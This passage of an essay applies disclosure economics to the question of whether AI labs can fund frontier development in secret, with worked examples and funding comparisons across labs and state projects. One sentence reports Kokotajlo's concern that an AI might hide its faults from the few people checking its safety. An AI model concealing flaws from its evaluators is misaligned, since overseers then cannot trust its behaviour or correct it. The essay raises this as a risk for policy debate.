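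AI labs don't fully meet the conditions for this result. Investors can't check a model's abilities by counting, as they could with apples, so they must rely on the lab's claims unless it lets them test the model. They also may not know whether the lab has any news. Halfway through a training run, its managers may not know how good the model will be, so investors can infer little from their silence. Finally, a lab's competitors may use what it discloses, whereas the apple seller loses nothing by disclosing.

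Robert Verrecchia added such a cost in 1983. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes his result: companies disclose only if their news is good enough to pass a threshold, and a higher cost of disclosure raises the threshold. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

threshold − cost of disclosure = average value of the companies that stay silent

Suppose investors think that a lab is equally likely to be worth any amount between zero and $100 billion. Labs worth less than some threshold stay silent, so investors value a silent lab at half the threshold, the average for that group. A lab at the threshold would gain the other half by disclosing, and it breaks even if that gain equals the cost of disclosure, so the threshold is twice the cost. If disclosure costs $10 billion, labs worth less than $20 billion stay silent. If it costs $25 billion, labs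 worth less than $50 billion stay silent, and if it costs $50 billion, no lab gains by disclosing. Investors still treat silence as bad news, but they can infer less from it when disclosure costs more.

Verrecchia later found that the disclosure threshold falls when managers have more precise information, because investors then penalize silence more. Investors would therefore penalize a lab less for staying silent if it had only a rough idea of what its new model can do than if it had a full set of test results.

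### Telling investors part of the secret

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) considers a company that must sell shares to pay for a promising project. It cannot explain the project to investors without also explaining it to potential competitors. If it keeps quiet, investors don't know how good its prospects are, and it has to sell the shares for less than they are worth.

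In the full version of the model, published as Bhattacharya and Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1983), several companies race to make the same innovation. What a company knows affects how likely it is to succeed and how soon. It can disclose some of this knowledge to show investors how much it has, but the disclosure also helps its rivals, which makes the rest of its knowledge less valuable. This loss can make the disclosure convincing, because a company that bluffed, knowing little more than it disclosed, would give its rivals nearly everything it had.

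The same problem arises when an inventor sells an idea that a buyer could take after hearing it. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) finds that the inventor can give away part of the idea to signal what the rest is worth.

Anthropic did something similar when it announced its Mythos model and let selected users try it before closing its $65 billion funding round. Investors and competitors learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but Anthropic kept its training methods secret. Such an announcement is more credible than a claim in a pitch deck because outside users can contradict it.

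### A worked example

The amount of money a lab needs affects its choice between secrecy and disclosure. In this invented example, a lab will be worth $100 billion once it has the investors' money, but investors who know nothing about its secret will value it at only $50 billion, including the money they put in. Disclosing the secret would convince them of the lab's true worth but destroy a fraction *d* of that worth by helping competitors.

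Suppose that the lab needs 10. If it stays silent, investors want 10/50, or 20%, of the company. The founders keep 80% of a company worth 100, which is 80. If the lab discloses its secret, it is worth 100(1 − *d*), and investors receive shares worth exactly the 10 they paid. The founders keep

100(1 − *d*) − 10

This is more than 80 if *d* is below 10%. A lab that would lose a fifth of its value by talking should therefore stay silent and accept the low price.

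| Money raised | Share sold in silence | What founders keep in silence | What founders keep after disclosure | When the lab discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 80 | 90 − 100*d* | *d* below 10% |
| 40 | 80% | 20 | 60 − 100*d* | *d* below 40% |
| 60 | More than 100% | Impossible | 40 − 100*d* | *d* below 40%, or it cannot raise the money |

If the same lab needed to raise 40, it would disclose, because the founders would otherwise have to give up four fifths of the company. If it needed 60, it could not raise the money by selling shares without disclosing, since nobody would pay 60 for part of a company they think is worth 50. A lab that can finance itself in secret while it is small may therefore be unable to do so once it is large, even if neither its technology nor its rivals have changed.

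For any amount that the lab can raise in silence, it discloses if

*d* < (money raised ÷ value in silence) − (money raised ÷ true value)

The right-hand side is the extra share of the company that the founders give up by staying silent. It depends heavily on how suspicious investors are. If investors valued a silent lab at 80 instead of 50, a lab raising 40 would disclose only if *d* were below 10% (50% − 40%).

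Real investors may be less suspicious than the example assumes. Boone's study of companies that went public found that underpricing was about seven percentage points higher among those that had redacted a contract. If secrecy lowered the lab's price by that much, investors would value it at about 93, and the threshold at 40 would be only 3%. But those companies had hidden some terms of a contract, and investors would probably demand a much larger discount from a lab that hid what it was building.

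A lab can also tell a few investors in confidence. Suppose that public disclosure would destroy 20% of its value, and that each investor has a 2% chance of leaking. With 39 investors, the number Anthropic named in February 2026, the chance of a leak is about 55%, so the expected loss is

0.55 × 20% = 11%

With five investors, the chance of a leak is less than 10% and the expected loss is about 2%. A lab would therefore prefer to raise money from a handful of investors it trusts, but few investors can supply tens of billions of dollars each.

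A lab can also raise money by borrowing. Lenders care mainly about the chips that secure the loan, so a lab that borrows can hide its methods more easily than its scale.

### When a government would want less disclosure

In the example, the lab may reveal more than its government would like, even if the disclosure does not endanger the country. Suppose the lab raises 40 and *d* is 20%.

| | Silence | Disclosure |
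|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | 100 | 80 |
| Founders' part | 20 | 40 |
| Investors' part, for which they paid 40 | 80 | 40 |

The founders gain 20 by disclosing, but the company loses 20 of its value. Staying silent would make the investors richer at the founders' expense, so the founders have no financial reason to do it. If a foreign military could also use the information, the country would lose more than 20, but the founders' financial incentive to disclose would be the same.

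A government could persuade the founders to stay silent by paying them at least 20, for example through a grant or a generous contract. It would also have to check that they had a real secret.

The country might keep some of the 20, because domestic competitors would also learn from the disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) summarizes a model in which companies can innovate too much if nobody discloses anything, because they don't learn from each other. Mandatory disclosure also causes inefficiencies in the model. Boot and Vladimirov, two economists at the University of Amsterdam, write that disclosure rules make it easier for listed companies to raise outside money but can also leak information to competitors. If a government wants its labs to share safety research with each other but hide their progress from a foreign rival, a rule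 that makes them publish to everyone cannot achieve both.

### Owners, friends, parents and the state

A lab can avoid this choice if it doesn't need outside investors, or if its investors don't need persuading. Labs have been funded in several such ways, but only the largest sources of money could support one of OpenAI's size. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

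| Source of money | Example | Amount | Compared with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wealthy owner | The cluster that DeepSeek's parent began building in 2021 | about $0.15 billion | 0.3% |
| Trusting investors | Safe Superintelligence, up to April 2025 | about $3 billion | 6% |
| The state | The Manhattan Project, over its whole wartime life | about $35 billion in today's money | 70% |
| A parent company | Google's expected capex for 2026 | about $200 billion | 400% |

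The comparison is rough because Google's figure covers its whole business for one year, while the others cover several years or a single large purchase.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with a hedge fund called High-Flyer, which put about 1 billion yuan into a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. The new lab therefore began with good hardware and didn't have to pitch to outside investors. Liang could have kept its work secret, but he published its models and detailed papers on how it had trained them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that he named American export controls on chips as the main limit on Chinese progress, so money wasn't his main difficulty.

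An owner who funds a lab alone has no outside investors to answer to, but may still have to answer to the state. Harris and Harris cite a press report that the authorities told prospective investors in DeepSeek to go first to the Communist Party committee of Zhejiang Province for screening. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

A few people are now rich enough, on paper, to pay for a much larger lab, but most of their wealth is in shares of listed companies. Insiders at American companies must report their share sales within two business days. When Elon Musk sold billions of dollars of Tesla shares in 2022 to buy Twitter, anyone could read how many he had sold. Similar sales to fund a secret lab would reveal that the seller needed a great deal of cash, though not what the lab was building.

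Safe Superintelligence is the best example of a lab whose investors have tolerated silence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion by April 2025, at a reported $32 billion. It had no product or revenue, and the public knew almost nothing about its research.

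Sutskever's investors apparently relied on his record rather than assuming the worst, as Grossman's buyers would have, though they may also have seen results in private. In the terms of the example, his reputation raised the value they put on a silent lab. He has argued that $3 billion goes further than it seems, because the company doesn't spend any of it on serving customers. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave, it would rent 170,000–290,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is a large research budget, but less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Few researchers have Sutskever's reputation, and it hasn't yet been enough to raise $50 billion.

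Projects on that scale usually give investors something they can examine. The Gorgon gas project in Australia cost about $54 billion, and the oil companies that paid for it could drill test wells and sign long-term contracts with buyers before they built it. A secret lab would have to ask investors for as much money every year without any reserves or customers to show them.

Google can pay for a frontier lab out of its other business, and it has more freedom than most listed companies because its founders still control a majority of the votes. Hiding all of that spending would be harder, because a program as large as OpenAI's would take a quarter of Google's capital expenditure, and investors would ask what they were getting for it.

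The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how a state can hide a large expense. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The money came first from a presidential emergency fund and then from Army appropriations under vague headings. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few leaders of Congress what the money was for, and they got it approved without telling their colleagues its purpose. Even the vice president, Harry Truman, learned of the project only after President Roosevelt died (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*).

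The war made the Manhattan Project much easier to hide. The United States was spending more than $90 billion a year by 1945, so the project was a small part of the total. Today the entire American intelligence budget is a little over $100 billion a year, and the government publishes the total. A secret AI program the size of OpenAI's would take up about half of that budget. Congress could vote for more, but its members would want to know why the budget had grown by half.

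### Structures between private and public

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers several ways for a lab to reach more investors without a full American listing. A holding company that owned a large part of the lab could sell shares to the public while the lab stayed private. The lab could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose less. The SEC could also waive some of its rules.

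These structures would probably hide less than they seem to. If the holding company's main asset were the lab, its shareholders would need to know about the lab to value their shares. An offshore listing might reduce the legal duty to disclose, but Grossman's argument doesn't depend on that duty. Investors would pay less for shares they knew less about, especially if the lab had chosen its exchange to avoid disclosure.

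In June 2025, Bostrom listed the risk of divulging sensitive information to competitors among the main reasons for labs to stay private. The direct cost of complying with the rules for public companies, perhaps $100 million a year, hardly mattered. Private investors had supplied enough money until then, but he expected fewer of them to be able to keep up as costs rose into the hundreds of billions. Less than eighteen months later, SpaceX and Anthropic had both gone public. This fits his prediction, but Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately six months before its listing, so it may have listed to take advantage of a high share price rather than because private money was short.

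### Raising money openly and then going quiet

A lab could also raise money while it is still open and then stop talking. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its IPO added around $90 billion. Its purchase and lease obligations come to $70.7 billion over the following 12 months and then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Without any revenue, and ignoring salaries and other costs, the September cash would cover them for

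1 year + ($131.9 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ $117 billion per year ≈ 1.5 years

With the IPO money, it would last about 2.3 years. Anthropic could also keep earning revenue by selling its existing models while using better ones only for its own research. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $7.1 billion more from customers than it spent on compute, so it could do this without asking investors for money.

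But as a listed company, Anthropic must keep publishing accounts that show its spending, even if it withholds information about its unreleased models. To stop, it would have to leave the stock exchange and reduce its number of registered shareholders, generally to fewer than 300. Buying back just the 1.127 billion shares it sold in the IPO would cost $109 billion at the first day's closing price of about $97.

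OpenAI can keep more secret because it is still private. The $122 billion it raised in March, if it has received all of it, would cover the $82 billion of cash burn in its leaked forecast for 2026 and 2027. It could postpone its listing and publish no accounts until then, though its large investors would still receive some financial information and its suppliers would still report their sales. A private company must file public reports once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, not counting most employees who received shares as pay, so OpenAI would have to stay below that number.

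Silence can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a lab that had released a model every few months stopped, while its suppliers reported that it was still buying chips, a competitor could infer that it was developing a model in secret. A lab that had always been quiet, or that kept releasing weaker models on its usual schedule, would reveal less.

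### Does the need for money force labs into the open?

The usual argument that labs won't develop AI in secret is that investors reward growth in users and revenue, which a secret product can't bring. A popular product also attracts researchers. On this view, a lab that hid its best work would soon fall behind competitors that sold theirs and could therefore raise more money.

This argument is good but not decisive, because it assumes that the lab needs new money while it is being secretive. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, the critical period might last only months, and the lab would have built most of the data centers beforehand. Its computers would look much the same from outside whether they served customers or ran automated AI research. The lab could keep earning money from older models, or offer better ones to a few high-paying clients, such as trading firms.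 It might also need fewer employees, which would give it less reason to seek publicity and make leaks less likely.

Anthropic's accounts support this reply for a few months to a year or two, but not for much longer. The company's obligations grow so quickly that it will need either higher revenue or more investors, and higher revenue probably requires selling better models. A lab far ahead of its rivals could hold back its best models for longer than one only slightly ahead, because customers can leave as soon as a rival releases something better.

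### Three views on whether AI development should be secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that labs may well be able to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret and that they should promise not to. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, estimates that the public typically hears of a new capability three to nine months after a lab has it. He expects the leaders of a successful project to extend this delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He thinks they would probably tell the White House, partly so that it would treat any whistleblower as a traitor.

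His first objection is that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was safe. They would be in a hurry, and the AI might hide its faults from them. His second is that a tiny group would control the most powerful technology in the world and might use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning people might hold on to power to avoid being tried for earlier reckless decisions.

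Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what American labs are doing whether or not the American public does. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. He therefore wants labs to publish their best internal test results, explain publicly why they consider their systems safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The labs would still keep the model weights secret.

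The weakest part of his case is the claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. American companies spent much more in 2026 than in 2025, so they evidently were not at their limit in 2025, and news of a breakthrough could persuade investors to supply still more. Chinese labs that are short of chips may be less able to respond. His argument about safety doesn't depend on this claim, because more people could look for faults in a model if outsiders were allowed to test it.

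Financial disclosure would do little to produce the openness he wants, because a lab does not have to show in its accounts what its most advanced models can do or whether they are safe.

Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, also believe that China can find out what American labs are doing, but conclude that the labs need much better security. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they judge that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. It may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. They describe a national project with secure new data centers, government supervision and operations to disrupt China's program.

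Harris and Harris don't think the government could pay for all of this. When they wrote, the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta forecast a total of $720–740 billion for 2026, roughly 40% of that part of the budget. They would therefore keep private investors. If the project developed a model that it could safely sell, investors would receive the profits, and they might also pay less tax. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

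This division of costs makes sense, but the problem in the worked example remains. Investors would pay for a project whose best results they might never see, and officials would decide which models it could sell. Investors would therefore want a large discount or a guaranteed return. The government would then bear much of the financial risk, even though the money was formally private. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Congress might pay for the whole project after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do, but they expect that by then it would be too late to secure the project.

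Bostrom prefers a model in which one or more listed companies develop AGI under government regulation and foreigners, including the governments of rival states, may buy shares. He suggests a single country might own up to 20%. Rivals who shared in the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project, and rich and powerful shareholders everywhere would oppose any attempt to seize it. By contrast, a project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States.

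Bostrom's model gives up much of the secrecy that Harris and Harris want, because a company that sells shares worldwide must publish its accounts. It could still protect its methods. Bostrom would let the government vet technical staff and require other measures against espionage, and American defense contractors already combine public shareholders with secret work. But foreign investors would have to believe that the United States would let them keep their profits if AI became decisive for its security. To reassure them, Bostrom proposes treaties, data centers abroad and even switches that a group of countries could use together to stop the company's computers remotely. An American government worried enough about China to want secrecy is unlikely to accept such switches.

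He concedes that rivals would probably continue their own projects, since owning shares in an American company would not give them its technology. At most, he expects them to feel less urgency. The effect might be larger if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous, because a country that stopped would still own part of what the remaining project earned.
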